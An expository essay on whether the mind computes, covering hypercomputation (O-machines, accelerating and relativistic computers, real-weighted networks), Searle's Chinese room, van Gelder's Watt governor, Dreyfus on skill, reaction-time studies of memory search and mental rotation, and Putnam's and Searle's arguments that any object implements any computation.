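In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing (1938) asked what a machine could do if it had "some unspecified means" of solving a certain class of problems about whole numbers. He called this means an oracle and wrote that it cannot be a machine. But he described an ordinary Turing machine with an oracle attached as a "new kind of machine", the O-machine.

An O-machine follows a finite table, as a Turing machine does, except that one of its internal states calls the oracle. In that state, the oracle takes a marked string of symbols on the tape as input and puts the machine into one of two further states, one for "yes" and one for "no". The machine then continues with its table.

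Later writers usually suppose that the oracle gives the values of the halting function. An O-machine could then determine whether any given equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no Turing machine can do for every equation. It would write a program that tries every set of whole numbers and halts if it finds a solution, then use the oracle to find out whether that program halts.

The proof that the halting function is uncomputable does not rule out O-machines. That proof builds a program *q* that does the opposite of what the supposed halting machine predicts for it. If *q* contains an oracle, it is not a Turing machine, and the oracle's answers cover only Turing machines, so no contradiction follows. But Turing used a similar proof to show that no O-machine can determine which O-machines print infinitely many digits. A stronger oracle could determine this, but there would be another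 problem that machines with that oracle could not solve, and so on without end.

### Narrow and wide mechanism

Copeland uses O-machines to distinguish two views of the mind. Narrow mechanism is the view that the mind is equivalent to some Turing machine. Wide mechanism is the view that the mind is a machine, but possibly one that no Turing machine can imitate. In *Accelerating Turing Machines*, Copeland suggests that the brain might be an O-machine if we ignore limits such as death.

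This possibility is missing from a list that the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird published in 1987. Johnson-Laird gave three positions on the mind and computation, and thought the only alternative to them was that consciousness has no scientific explanation:

1. The brain is a computer, equivalent to some Turing machine.
2. A Turing machine could simulate the brain perfectly, but the brain is not a computer.
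3. No computing machine could simulate everything the brain does when we think.

Copeland, in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, adds two more possibilities. The first is that the brain is an O-machine. The second is that the brain is not an O-machine, but an O-machine could simulate it perfectly and no Turing machine could. Both are scientific hypotheses, since a theory that described the brain as an O-machine could state the machine's table exactly and specify which function the oracle supplies. To complete the explanation, scientists would have to find the physical process that acts as the oracle.

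One could defend Johnson-Laird by reading "computing machine" in position 3 as "Turing machine". Copeland's two hypotheses would then be versions of position 3, and the list would be complete. But position 3 would no longer imply that the brain isn't a computer.

Piccinini defines a mechanism as a set of organized parts that together produce some result. Most mechanisms, such as hearts and stomachs, compute nothing, so the mind could be a mechanism without being a Turing machine, an O-machine or any other kind of computer. Its functions might still be computable, as the solar system's are, or uncomputable, as Penrose believes. To find out, we would need to know what the mind's parts do.

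Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind beyond the scope*, list several obvious features that brains have and Turing machines lack, including constant interaction with the surroundings, many processes at once, operation in real time and true randomness. They argue that cognitive scientists need richer models than Turing machines to describe these features, but that none of the features lets a system compute an uncomputable function.

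### Infinitely many steps in two seconds

One way to get the effect of an oracle is to speed up an ordinary machine. Bertrand Russell remarked in 1914 that if a runner covers half a course in half a minute, the next quarter in a quarter of a minute, and so on, the whole course takes a minute. He later said that a person whose skill grew so fast that each operation took half as long as the one before could complete infinitely many operations in a finite time. He thought this "medically impossible" but not logically impossible.

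An accelerating Turing machine works in this way. If its first operation takes one second, its second takes half a second and its third a quarter. After 21 operations it has about a millionth of a second left before two seconds are up, and it performs all its remaining operations in that time. To find out whether a program *p* halts on an input *x*, it does the following:

1. It writes 0 on a particular square, the answer square.
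2. It carries out the steps that *p* would take on *x*, one after another.
3. If *p* halts, it returns to the answer square, changes the 0 to 1, and halts.

The user looks at the answer square after two seconds. If *p* halts, it does so after finitely many steps, so the machine has had time to write the 1. If *p* runs forever, the machine never goes back to the square, which still holds 0.

This seems to contradict the proof that no Turing machine computes the halting function, since the accelerating machine follows an ordinary machine table. Copeland replies that the proof concerns machines that halt once they have produced the answer. The program *q* in the proof has to act on a "no". When the answer is "no", the accelerating machine never reaches a step at which it could act, and the user can tell that the 0 is final only by checking a clock.

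Shagrir (2004) concludes in *Super-tasks, accelerating Turing machines and uncomputability* that no accelerating Turing machine solves the halting problem, although some other accelerating devices do. Copeland and Shagrir (2011) argue in *Do accelerating turing machines compute the uncomputable?* that whether these machines compute uncomputable functions depends on what we mean by "accelerating Turing machine" and "computation". This question hardly matters for the philosophy of mind, because the machine and a user with a clock would together form a system that gives every value of an uncomputable function.

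A more serious worry is whether anything could finish infinitely many steps. In 1954 the philosopher James Thomson imagined someone pressing the button of a lamp infinitely many times in two minutes. He argued that the lamp could be neither on nor off at the end, because every press that turned it on was followed by one that turned it off, and vice versa. Benacerraf pointed out, and Thomson accepted, that every press happens before the two minutes are up, so the presses don't determine whether the lamp is on or off at the end.

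Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, uses Benacerraf's reply to argue against the accelerating machine. If the steps imply nothing about what comes after them, they do not determine what is on the answer square after two seconds. Adding a rule that a square always keeps the last symbol written on it would not always solve this. If a machine writes each digit of π in turn on the same square, the rule requires the square to hold the last digit of π, which does not exist.

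A weaker rule avoids the contradiction. If a symbol stays the same from some moment until the two seconds are up, it is still there at the end. The answer square changes at most once after the first 0, so this rule determines what it holds at the end. The π square keeps changing until the end, so the rule does not apply to it. Müller objects that an unchanged 0 counts as the machine's output only if it is the effect of infinitely many steps. But a symbol doesn't need a cause to stay where it is, and the user can infer from the 0 that no step changed it.

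The accelerating machine therefore seems logically possible, but it conflicts with physics. If the scanner moves one centimetre per step and the first step takes one second, the scanner would have to travel faster than light by the 36th step.

### Relativistic computers

Other designs replace the accelerating machine with an ordinary one and rely on Einstein's theory of gravity, in which clocks in different places can run at different rates. In some situations the theory allows, a computer could run forever by its own clock while only a finite time passed for its user. The user would start the computer on a program and travel to a place, perhaps inside a rotating black hole, from which the computer's endless future lies in the past. The computer would send a signal if the program halted, so a user who arrived without receiving one would know that the program runs forever.

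István Németi and colleagues maintain that such a computer is consistent with accepted scientific principles and that people might one day build one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is also a counterexample to Gandy's claim that his four conditions cover every discrete deterministic device. But the computer would need unlimited memory and energy, and would have to run forever without fault. Even if all this were possible, a brain could not work in a similar way, because differences in gravity within a skull have almost no effect on the rate of clocks.

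### Neural networks with exact weights

The proposal that comes closest to brains is from the computer scientists Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag, who published it in the 1990s. They studied networks of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative, or 1 if the total is more than 1. What a network of fixed size can compute depends on its weights:

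| Weights | What the networks can compute |
|---|---|
| Whole numbers | Only what a machine with finitely many states and no tape can compute |
| Fractions, such as 3/7 | Exactly what Turing machines can compute |
| Any real numbers | Every function from finite strings of symbols to yes or no, given enough time |

The network's extra power comes from weights with infinitely many exact digits. The digits of a single weight could encode which programs halt, like the bias of the coin that could help a machine solve the halting problem. The network could read the digits one at a time until it reached the relevant one. Copeland similarly suggests that an exact quantity of electric charge could serve as an oracle, since its size could encode the same digits.

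The network brings the next digit to the front by doubling the number and dropping the whole part, as in the doubling example of chaos. Each step also doubles any error in the weight, so a slightly inexact weight soon gives useless digits.

### Noise

In 1998, Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that noise, however slight, reduces such networks to the power of machines with finitely many states and no tape. Their theorem applies to networks of fixed size whose units' values stay within a fixed range. The noise must blur those values at every step, and the network must give the right answer with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin. Under these conditions, states that are very close together lead to almost the same results, so only finitely many differences between states matter.

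Brains plausibly meet most of these conditions, since neurons are noisy and their voltages stay within limits. But a person can also write things down, and with unlimited paper a noisy system could in principle recover the digits of an exact weight by averaging a huge number of readings. A machine could recover the digits of a coin's bias in the same way, and both methods would be impractically slow.

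The philosopher David Chalmers argued informally in 1996 that background noise limits useful precision, so a Turing machine that calculated a system's state slightly more precisely than this limit would do as well as the system reliably can. Copeland objects that precision might be finite at every moment and still have no fixed limit. Each increase in precision might then require a new program, with no general method for finding the next one.

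Copeland's objection is logically correct, but it applies to the brain only if the brain's noise could become as small as we like. Copeland also cites Siegelmann and Sontag's work on networks with limited precision, but there the number of digits the network needs grows with the number of steps, so a constant level of noise would still prevent the network from computing uncomputable functions.

### Whether the uncomputability is put in at the start

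The logician Martin Davis argued in 2004 that Siegelmann's networks produce uncomputable results only because their weights are uncomputable. If every weight is a computable number, the network computes only computable functions. To build a network that solved the halting problem, an engineer would have to set a weight to a number whose digits already contain all the answers.

This is a convincing reason to deny that the networks offer a new method of solving problems. It does not prove that a brain's functions are computable, because nature could give a brain an uncomputable weight without anybody calculating it. If weights could take any exact value, almost all of them would be uncomputable. But the digits of such a weight would most likely be random, and very unlikely to encode the halting function or anything else useful. The brain would then carry out an uncomputable function without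 being any more intelligent.

Davis's objection does not apply to machines that produce uncomputable results from a computable start. Accelerating and relativistic computers run ordinary finite programs, and Pour-El and Richards's wave begins in a computable state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise distinguishes "uncomputability in, uncomputability out" from Cubitt's results about materials. These cases depend on unusual physical conditions rather than uncomputable inputs.

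### Evidence from behaviour and from brains

Suppose somebody found a device, or a person, that seemed to give the values of the halting function. We could collect only finitely many answers, and a lookup table could produce them all. Our observations therefore could not prove that the device or person computes an uncomputable function.

As with multiplication, we would have to rely on what we knew about how the device works. Copeland makes a related point about oracles. Even if a large enough table could imitate everything a machine did in a finite world, the best account of how the machine works might still be that it would compute an uncomputable function given unlimited time and memory.

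The answers would be some evidence, though. If the device's answer was that a program halts, we could run the program and perhaps confirm it. If the answer was that a program runs forever, mathematicians might later prove it right. A long record of correct answers to very hard cases would need explaining, although the explanation might be an ingenious ordinary program. A well-tested physical theory that predicted the device's behaviour would be much stronger evidence.

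In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó posed a problem that requires finding out which Turing machines of a given size halt when they start on a blank tape. Mathematicians finished this work for machines with five states and two symbols only in 2024, with a computer-checked proof. We would not expect people to take this long if they had access to a halting oracle, but this doesn't rule out the possibility that the brain computes some other uncomputable function.

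In *Introduction to Hypercomputation*, Copeland and Proudfoot (2000), who are sympathetic to the subject, wrote that nobody knew whether anyone could build a hypercomputer, and described the idea that the brain is one as speculation. That is still a fair description. No experiment has found a process in neurons that a Turing machine could not simulate to the accuracy that noise allows, or a quantity in the brain that remains exact enough to store an unlimited number of digits.

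## Why a computable function does not make thinking a computation

Even if the brain contains nothing like an oracle and the computability claim is true, it would still be an open question whether people think by computing. The philosophers John Searle, Timothy van Gelder and Hubert Dreyfus gave very different reasons for doubting that they do, and psychologists have run experiments to find out which processes people use.

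### The Chinese room

Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, separates three questions: whether a computer can simulate the brain, whether the mind is a program, and whether the brain is a computer. His answer to the first, as we have seen, is yes. His answer to the second is no. (The third depends on a separate argument, that computation exists only relative to an observer.)

Searle's (1980) reason for saying no is a thought experiment in *Minds, brains, and programs*. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Most readers would say that he did not eat it, although the story never mentions this, and Schank's programs could draw similar conclusions. Some people inferred that the programs understood the stories, and that the way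 they worked explained how people understand stories.

Searle imagines being locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and a rule book in English tells him which symbols to pass back. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the symbols coming in are stories and questions, or that the ones going out are answers. Eventually nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The people outside also send him questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. To them, his Chinese answers are as good as his English ones, but he understands only the English.

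The argument is as follows:

1. A person could carry out any program for answering questions in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of symbols.
2. The person would not come to understand Chinese by doing so.
3. So carrying out a program is not enough for understanding.
4. Minds understand things, so there is more to having a mind than running a program.

Searle allows that a program could match a Chinese speaker's replies, so his argument does not depend on anything being uncomputable. He also claims more than Block, whose lookup table is only one strange way of producing sensible replies. Searle thinks his example covers every program, because he could follow the rules of any of them, including one that worked exactly as a Chinese speaker's mind does.

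### The systems reply

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stock of symbols and his scrap paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Yee, in *Turing Machines and Semantic Symbol Processing*, supports this reply with the theory of computation. When a universal machine runs a program, there are two machines, the universal machine and the one the program describes. The first takes both the program and the data as input, the second takes only the data, and they compute different functions. Searle plays the role of the universal machine, so his lack of understanding doesn't show that the second machine lacks it too.

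The machine that adds one to a binary number illustrates this. A person could follow its three-row table without knowing that the marks are digits, and would see the job as changing some marks and leaving others alone. The process would still turn the numeral for eleven into the numeral for twelve. Yee acknowledges that this shows only that something other than Searle *might* understand. To conclude that it does, we would have to trust Turing's test or know that the program does what the brains of Chinese speakers do.

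Searle replies that he could memorize the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would still understand no Chinese, and neither would the system, because "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him". This doesn't follow, because a process inside a person can do things that the person can't. For example, your immune system can distinguish one virus from another.

Searle also objects that the systems reply would attribute understanding to too many things. We can describe a stomach as processing information, so we might have to say that stomachs understand. Defenders can answer that only some programs produce understanding, and that nothing a stomach does resembles what goes on in a speaker of Chinese. They then have to explain which programs do produce it. The Chinese room therefore does not prove that programs cannot understand, though nobody has proved that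 any program would make the room understand.

Even if Searle's Chinese room argument is right, it does not refute every form of computationalism. He notes that many people who think there is more to a mind than a program still hold that mental processes are computations on symbols in the head. The symbols might get their meaning from something else, such as their connections with things in the world. Searle calls the view that the brain is a digital computer "cognitivism", and he accepts that the Chinese room does not settle whether this view is true.

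### Simulated storms

Suppose a program simulated every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain while the speaker read a story. Searle argues that he could run the same simulation with water pipes, opening and closing valves in place of the connections between neurons, and that neither he nor the pipes would understand the story. He thinks the simulation would copy the pattern of firing but leave out the power of real neurons to produce understanding.

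He supports this by pointing out that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighborhood or a simulated rainstorm to "leave us all drenched", and that a computer simulation of milk production gives no milk. He says that expecting a simulation of understanding to understand confuses simulation with duplication.

This is a good reason not to infer that something thinks merely because it simulates a thinker. But some simulations do duplicate what they simulate. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator in full detail really does add, and one that simulates a chess player makes real moves and can beat a person. Simulated rain leaves people dry because it contains no water. Adding requires only the right relations between inputs, intermediate steps and outputs, and a simulated calculator has these too.

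The dispute is therefore about whether a simulation of thinking would itself be thinking, as a simulation of addition is addition, or would only model it, as a simulation of rain only models rain. Chalmers argues in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012) that the right organization is enough for a mind, whatever the parts are made of. Searle thinks that the mind depends on the biology of the brain, as milk depends on the biology of the breast, though he allows that other materials might also have the necessary powers. The answer may differ between kinds of thinking. Simulated mental arithmetic seems to be real arithmetic, but it is much less obvious that a simulation of pain would be felt as pain.

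If Chalmers is right, a good enough simulation of a thinker would think. But this alone would not show that the original thinker computes. A simulation could have the right organization because it runs a program, while a brain could have the same organization because of how its cells affect one another. To infer computationalism, we would also need the premise that the relevant organization is itself computational.

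### Two ways to control a steam engine

Van Gelder's argument concerns the process rather than what the process is made of. An eighteenth-century steam engine had to turn its flywheel at a steady speed, although the steam pressure and the load kept changing. Hutson (2021), in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, sets out van Gelder's description of how a computational device might do this:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
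2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they are the same, return to step 1.
4. Otherwise, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate how far to move the valve.
5. Move the valve and return to step 1.

James Watt solved the problem without measuring or calculating anything in this way. The flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and up, which partly closes the steam valve and slows the engine. When the engine slows down, the arms fall and the valve opens.

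Sotomayor, Mello and Braga, in *Bifurcation Analysis of the Watt Governor System*, give standard equations for this device, which engineers call a centrifugal governor:

- Acceleration of the arms = ω² sin φ cos φ − (*g*/*l*) sin φ − (*b*/*m*)*v*
- Acceleration of the flywheel = (μ cos φ − *F*)/*I*

In the first equation, φ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, *v* is how fast that angle is changing, and ω is how fast the spindle turns. The first term is the tendency of the spinning balls to swing outwards. The second is the pull of gravity, where *g* is the strength of gravity and *l* is the length of the arms. The third is friction, where *b* is its strength and *m* is the mass of each ball. In the second equation, μ cos φ is the driving force of the steam, which falls as the arms rise and close the valve. *F* is the load, and *I* measures how hard it is to change the flywheel's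 speed.

We can use these equations to calculate what the engine will do. Suppose the arms are half a metre long and stay at 60 degrees while the spindle turns about once a second, so that the outward tendency balances gravity. If the spindle speeds up to 7 radians per second, or about 1.1 turns, the first term becomes 21.2 and the second stays at 17.0, so the arms begin to accelerate outwards at 4.2 radians per second per second. A computer can treat this acceleration as constant for a hundredth of a second, work out the new angle and speeds, and repeat. Shorter steps give a more accurate answer, so the function from the engine's starting state and load to its later speed is computable.

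The equations also predict behaviour that is not obvious from looking at the device. Even with the governor, a load 10 per cent heavier makes this engine settle at a speed about 5 per cent lower. The steady speed is stable only if there is enough friction. Sotomayor and colleagues recount that in the nineteenth century, improvements in design made governed engines *less* steady, until James Clerk Maxwell and Ivan Vyshnegradskii worked out the conditions for stability.

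But the governor doesn't take the steps that the computer takes. The hundredths of a second are part of our method of calculating, and we could have chosen thousandths. In the engine, the arms affect the valve and the flywheel affects the arms continuously and at the same time. Piccinini makes a similar point about science in general. Scientists usually turn to computer simulation because most equations have no solution that can be written as a formula, whether or not the thing they are studying computes.

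Van Gelder proposed that thinking might be more like the governor than like the computational device. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), he gave this idea the slogan "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" and defended it as an open empirical hypothesis. A dynamical system is one whose state changes over time according to a rule, which scientists usually write as equations like those above.

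Hutson describes a possible example from the brain. Christine Skarda and Walter Freeman recorded electrical activity in the part of a rabbit's brain that first receives signals about smells. They concluded that this activity is chaotic until the rabbit smells something, and that each smell the rabbit has learned then draws the activity into a different repeating pattern. On this account, the activity settles into the pattern for the right smell without the rabbit searching through a list of smells.

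### Whether the governor computes after all

Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. He argued that the two are merely connected, and only loosely, because the arms take time to respond. Hutson reports William Bechtel's reply that the angle does more than vary with the speed, because the valve uses it as a stand-in for the speed. Bechtel grants that a delay can make the angle misleading, but says a misleading representation is still a representation. He adds that we understand why the governor works only when we see that the angle stands in for the speed.

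These replies are convincing that the governor contains a representation, but they do not show that it follows an algorithm. Something can represent a quantity without following a step-by-step procedure, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer represents temperature.

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, go further and argue that every control system contains computation. In their theory, a physical device computes when someone or something uses its physical changes to find the result of an abstract process. The governor's moving parts turn the engine's speed into a setting for the valve, so they compute how far the speed is from what it should be. The engine and governor together are not a computer, because their output is a steady speed, not an answer. Horsman and colleagues conclude that philosophers should choose a different example of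 a device that does not compute.

Their sense of "compute" is so wide, however, that it also covers a strip of metal that bends with the temperature and switches on a heater. If the brain computes only in this sense, we learn little about how people reason. Their theory also requires something for which the device computes. In the governor's case, this is the engine, standing in for the engineer who designed it. Brains had no designer, so something else would have to fill this role. Horsman and colleagues allow that it need not be a person, and think a bacterium can fill it.

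We may also find computation in a device only because we chose to describe it that way. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, derived equations in which the governor has a model of the engine and acts to reduce errors in its predictions. They think this model exists only as an observer's description, and that almost any system can be described in similar terms.

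Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, objects that van Gelder used "computation" to mean the manipulation of symbols, although people who study the brain as a network of simple units also call their theories computational. Van Gelder's main example of a dynamical theory in psychology was Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend's model of decision-making. The model consists of continuous equations, yet they wrote that a neural system carries out the computations. Eliasmith also objects that van Gelder explains only by analogy how a brain is supposed to resemble a governor.

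The analogy is weak evidence about brains, but the governor shows that a process can have a computable function without carrying out any algorithm for it. Mitchell, in *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, suggests that a full account of thinking will need both kinds of theory, and will have to explain how structures that process information can emerge from a changing physical system. If so, the brain could be both a computer and a dynamical system.

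### Skill without rules

Dreyfus accepted that the brain's behaviour might in principle be calculable from physics. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that this does not support what he called the psychological assumption, that people think by processing information according to formal rules. We can calculate the planets' motion with equations, but this does not show that the planets solve equations as they move.

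One of his examples, which he took from Michael Polanyi, is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side stays up by steering towards that side. For a given lean, the radius of the curve must grow with the square of the speed. A cyclist leaning 5 degrees needs a radius of about 29 metres at 5 metres per second, and about 117 metres at 10 metres per second. Good cyclists' riding fits this rule, but most have never heard of it, and knowing it would not help a beginner.

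Dreyfus thought much of everyday skill is like this. With his brother Stuart, he argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that beginners follow rules and experts mostly do not. Learner drivers may change gear at a particular speed because an instructor told them to, while experienced drivers respond to the whole situation. The brothers asked Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, to add numbers he heard at about one per second while he played chess at five seconds a move. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

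This is evidence that Kaplan was not choosing his moves by conscious analysis. It comes from only one player, though, and he may have been following rules unconsciously. Computationalists have usually been interested in unconscious processes, so they can accept the result.

Dreyfus made a more general argument. A rule applies only in some situations, so a person must recognize which situation they are in. If recognizing it takes another rule, that rule also needs a rule for applying it, and so on forever. Dreyfus concluded that people can follow rules only because they can cope with situations without following rules.

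This is a good argument if following a rule means consulting it, as a novice cook consults a recipe. It doesn't apply to a machine that carries out its table automatically. The adding machine needs no further rule for recognizing a 1, because it is built to respond to that symbol. A computationalist can say the same of the brain's most basic operations.

The argument from skill still matters because it distinguishes levels of description. Turing pointed out that people without complete rules of conduct might still obey complete laws of behaviour. Dreyfus in effect warned against inferring from such laws that people follow rules in their heads. Both could be right, since a computer could solve the equations for every particle in a cyclist's body without any part of the calculation having to correspond to a rule about cycling.

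### Same outputs or same algorithm

Finding a program that gives the same answers as people is not enough to show how they think. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn calls a program *weakly equivalent* to a person if both carry out the same function, and *strongly equivalent* if it also uses the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations.

Selection sort and merge sort are weakly equivalent, since they give the same sorted list. We can tell them apart by timing them. Doubling the length of a long list makes selection sort take about four times as long, but merge sort only a little more than twice as long. Pylyshyn thought psychologists could use the same kind of evidence to study people. If a program is strongly equivalent to a person, the problems that take it more steps should generally take the person more time.

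Predicting how long a computation takes requires an assumption about how long each step takes. Hutson lists the lack of this information as a fault of computational theories, because the order of the steps does not determine their duration. Psychologists can add the missing assumption and test it together with the algorithm, but if the prediction fails, they cannot know from that alone which of the two is wrong.

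### Searching memory

In 1966 the psychologist Saul Sternberg published an experiment on how people search their memory. On each trial, a person saw a list of one to six different digits, one at a time, for 1.2 seconds each. Two seconds after the last one, a test digit appeared. The person pulled one lever if the test digit had been on the list and another if it had not, trying to respond as quickly as possible without making mistakes. Because the lists were short, errors were rare, and Sternberg could concentrate on response times.

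The average time was about 397 milliseconds plus 38 milliseconds for each digit on the list. Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one after another, taking about 38 milliseconds per comparison. The 397 milliseconds would cover everything else, such as seeing the test digit and pulling the lever.

He also drew a more surprising conclusion. Suppose that people stop as soon as they find a match. When the test digit is on a list of four, they will find it after one, two, three or four comparisons, which is 2.5 on average. When it is not on the list, they must always make all four. Each extra digit should therefore add only half as much time to "yes" answers as to "no" answers. If people always go through the whole list, it should add the same amount to both:

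| Digits on the list | "No" answers | "Yes" answers, if people stop at a match | "Yes" answers, if people search the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 435 ms | 435 ms | 435 ms |
| 2 | 473 ms | 454 ms | 473 ms |
| 4 | 549 ms | 492 ms | 549 ms |
| 6 | 625 ms | 530 ms | 625 ms |

Sternberg found that the time rose at about the same rate for both answers, so he concluded that people search the whole list even after finding the digit. This could be quicker than stopping at the match if checking whether a match has occurred takes longer than making a comparison, because people would check only once, at the end.

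All these possible searches compute the same function, which maps a list and a test digit to "yes" or "no". Sternberg ran his experiment to find out which algorithm people use for it, and proving that the function is computable could not have answered that question.

### Parallel searches that look serial

James Townsend showed in the early 1970s that Sternberg's results fit a very different process. In this process, a person compares the test digit with all the remembered digits at once, but has a fixed amount of processing capacity to share among the comparisons. With four digits, each comparison starts at a quarter of full speed. Whenever one finishes, the remaining comparisons share its capacity.

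Suppose also that a comparison's chance of finishing in the next millisecond does not depend on how long it has already been going. If one comparison at full speed takes 38 milliseconds on average, four comparisons at quarter speed will produce their first result after 38 milliseconds on average. The remaining three will produce the next result after another 38, and so on. Searching four digits therefore takes 152 milliseconds on average, the same as comparing them one by one. The two processes also give exactly the same distribution of times, so no amount of data from Sternberg's experiment could distinguish them.

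Townsend did not conclude that the question has no answer. With Georgie Nozawa, he published a method in 1995 that slows down particular comparisons, for example by making an item harder to see. Imagine that a person has to finish two comparisons, each of which normally takes 40 milliseconds, and that we can slow either one to 60:

| | Neither slowed | One slowed | Both slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
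| One after the other | 80 ms | 100 ms | 120 ms |
| Both at once | 40 ms | 60 ms | 60 ms |

If the comparisons happen one after the other, the delays add up. If they happen at once, the slower comparison determines the total time, so slowing both adds no more delay than slowing one. Because times vary from trial to trial, the actual test compares whole distributions of times. It also assumes that slowing one comparison has no effect on the other, which would be false if the two shared capacity, as in Townsend's earlier model.

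Other evidence counts against Sternberg's own account. In 1978 Stephen Monsell found that people respond faster when the test digit or letter is one they saw very recently. A search that always goes through the whole list should take the same time wherever the match is. Perhaps on such trials people respond to how familiar the item seems, without searching at all. That would be closer to the rabbit's sense of smell than to Sternberg's search through a list.

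### Turning shapes in the mind

In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler used response times to study a process that seems less like a list of steps. They showed people pairs of drawings of solid shapes made of cubes. Some pairs showed the same shape, often from different angles, and others showed a shape and its mirror image. People took about one second to recognize that two shapes were the same when the drawings showed them at the same angle, and about one second more for every 60 degrees between them. Many people said they imagined turning one shape until it matched the other.

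A standard computer program would not show this pattern. Given the angle, it can turn a shape with nine multiplications for each corner, whether the angle is 20 degrees or 160. Such a program could always give the right answer and so be weakly equivalent to the people in the experiment, but its response times would suggest that it was not strongly equivalent.

A program that turned a shape one degree at a time would also take longer for larger angles, so Shepard and Metzler's result does not show that the mind contains something that turns smoothly, like the arms of a governor. Pylyshyn suggested that people take longer because they know real objects take longer to turn further, and imagine the turning accordingly. In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson argued more generally that, for any theory about mental images, someone could construct a theory about sentence-like descriptions that predicts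 the same behaviour.

Anderson's argument concerns only behaviour, so brain recordings might help. In 1989 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues reported training a monkey to move its arm at right angles to the direction of a light. They combined the activity of many neurons in the part of the brain that controls movement to estimate the direction the neurons favoured at each moment. This direction began near the light and turned gradually towards the direction the monkey then moved. The recordings make it less likely that the monkey's brain jumped straight to the final direction. But the activity of one group of neurons might have faded as another's grew, which would make the combined direction appear to turn. Even if something in the brain did pass through every direction in between, it might have done so by calculating each direction from the last.

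## What makes a physical system compute

Psychologists who try to find out which algorithm people use assume that a physical process can really carry out one computation and not another. Hilary Putnam and John Searle each argued that almost any object carries out almost any computation. If they are right, computationalism is true of brains only in the sense that it is true of rocks, and we learn nothing about thinking from it. This would be worse for computationalists than the bold physical thesis, which implies that a stomach's behaviour is computable but not that the stomach is a computer.

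### Putnam's rock

Putnam, an early defender of computationalism, turned against it in a 1988 book. Chalmers (1996) explains Putnam's argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* The argument concerns finite automata, which are machines with finitely many states and no tape. The simplest kind has no inputs, and its table gives the state that follows each state. One such automaton alternates forever between two states, A and B.

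A rock in the morning sun, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seems to do the same. Suppose that the rock warms by a tenth of a degree every minute. We can decide that 20.0 and 20.2 degrees count as A, and that 20.1 and 20.3 degrees count as B. The rock then goes through the sequence ABAB, as the table requires. With different labels, the same rock follows the table of an automaton that counts to three and stays there:

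| Time | Temperature | Labels for the alternating automaton | Labels for the counting automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 20.0° | A | 1 |
| 12:01 | 20.1° | B | 2 |
| 12:02 | 20.2° | A | 3 |
| 12:03 | 20.3° | B | 3 |

Putnam argued that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because it constantly receives radiation and gravitational influences from its changing surroundings. Each minute therefore brings a new state, which can be labeled as any state of an automaton. He concluded that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton that takes no inputs. It would follow that rocks have minds, if implementing the right automaton were enough for having one.

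Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run every program, including any that a brain runs.

### States and inputs that never occurred

Chalmers replies that implementation requires more than a matching history. The system must go from every state to the correct next one, however it reached that state, and this includes states that never occurred. The rock went from 20.0 to 20.1 degrees only because the sun was shining, and it might have cooled if a cloud had passed over. State A therefore does not reliably lead to state B, even though it did that morning.

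The problem is more obvious for automata with inputs. Consider a lamp with a button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. Someone presses the button at 12:00 and 12:01 but not at 12:02, so the lamp is off, on, off and off at the four times in the table. We can label the rock's four temperatures to match. But if nobody had pressed the button at 12:01, the lamp would still have been on at 12:02. The rock would have reached 20.2 degrees anyway, which we labeled "off". The rock therefore does not implement the lamp's automaton.

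Copeland objects that we have to work out what the automaton would do before we can label each temperature, so the rock adds nothing to the calculation.

Chalmers noticed that his own requirement was still too weak. He proved that an object implements every automaton without inputs if it contains a clock, which goes reliably through a series of different states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone leaves it. The clock solves the cloud problem, and the dial's other settings provide physical states to stand for the automaton states that never came up. He thinks this is harmless, because an automaton without inputs can only go through a fixed sequence of states, and minds can respond in more than one way.

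The corresponding result for automata with inputs is harder to accept. Two devices could both print 0 at every step, whatever numbers we type, even though one does nothing else and the other works out whether each number is prime. If we give the first device a dial and a memory that records everything we type, the memory will be in a different state after every possible series of inputs. We can then label each of its states with the state that the prime-testing device would have reached, and these labels are correct even for inputs that nobody typed. According to the definition, the simple device now tests for primes.

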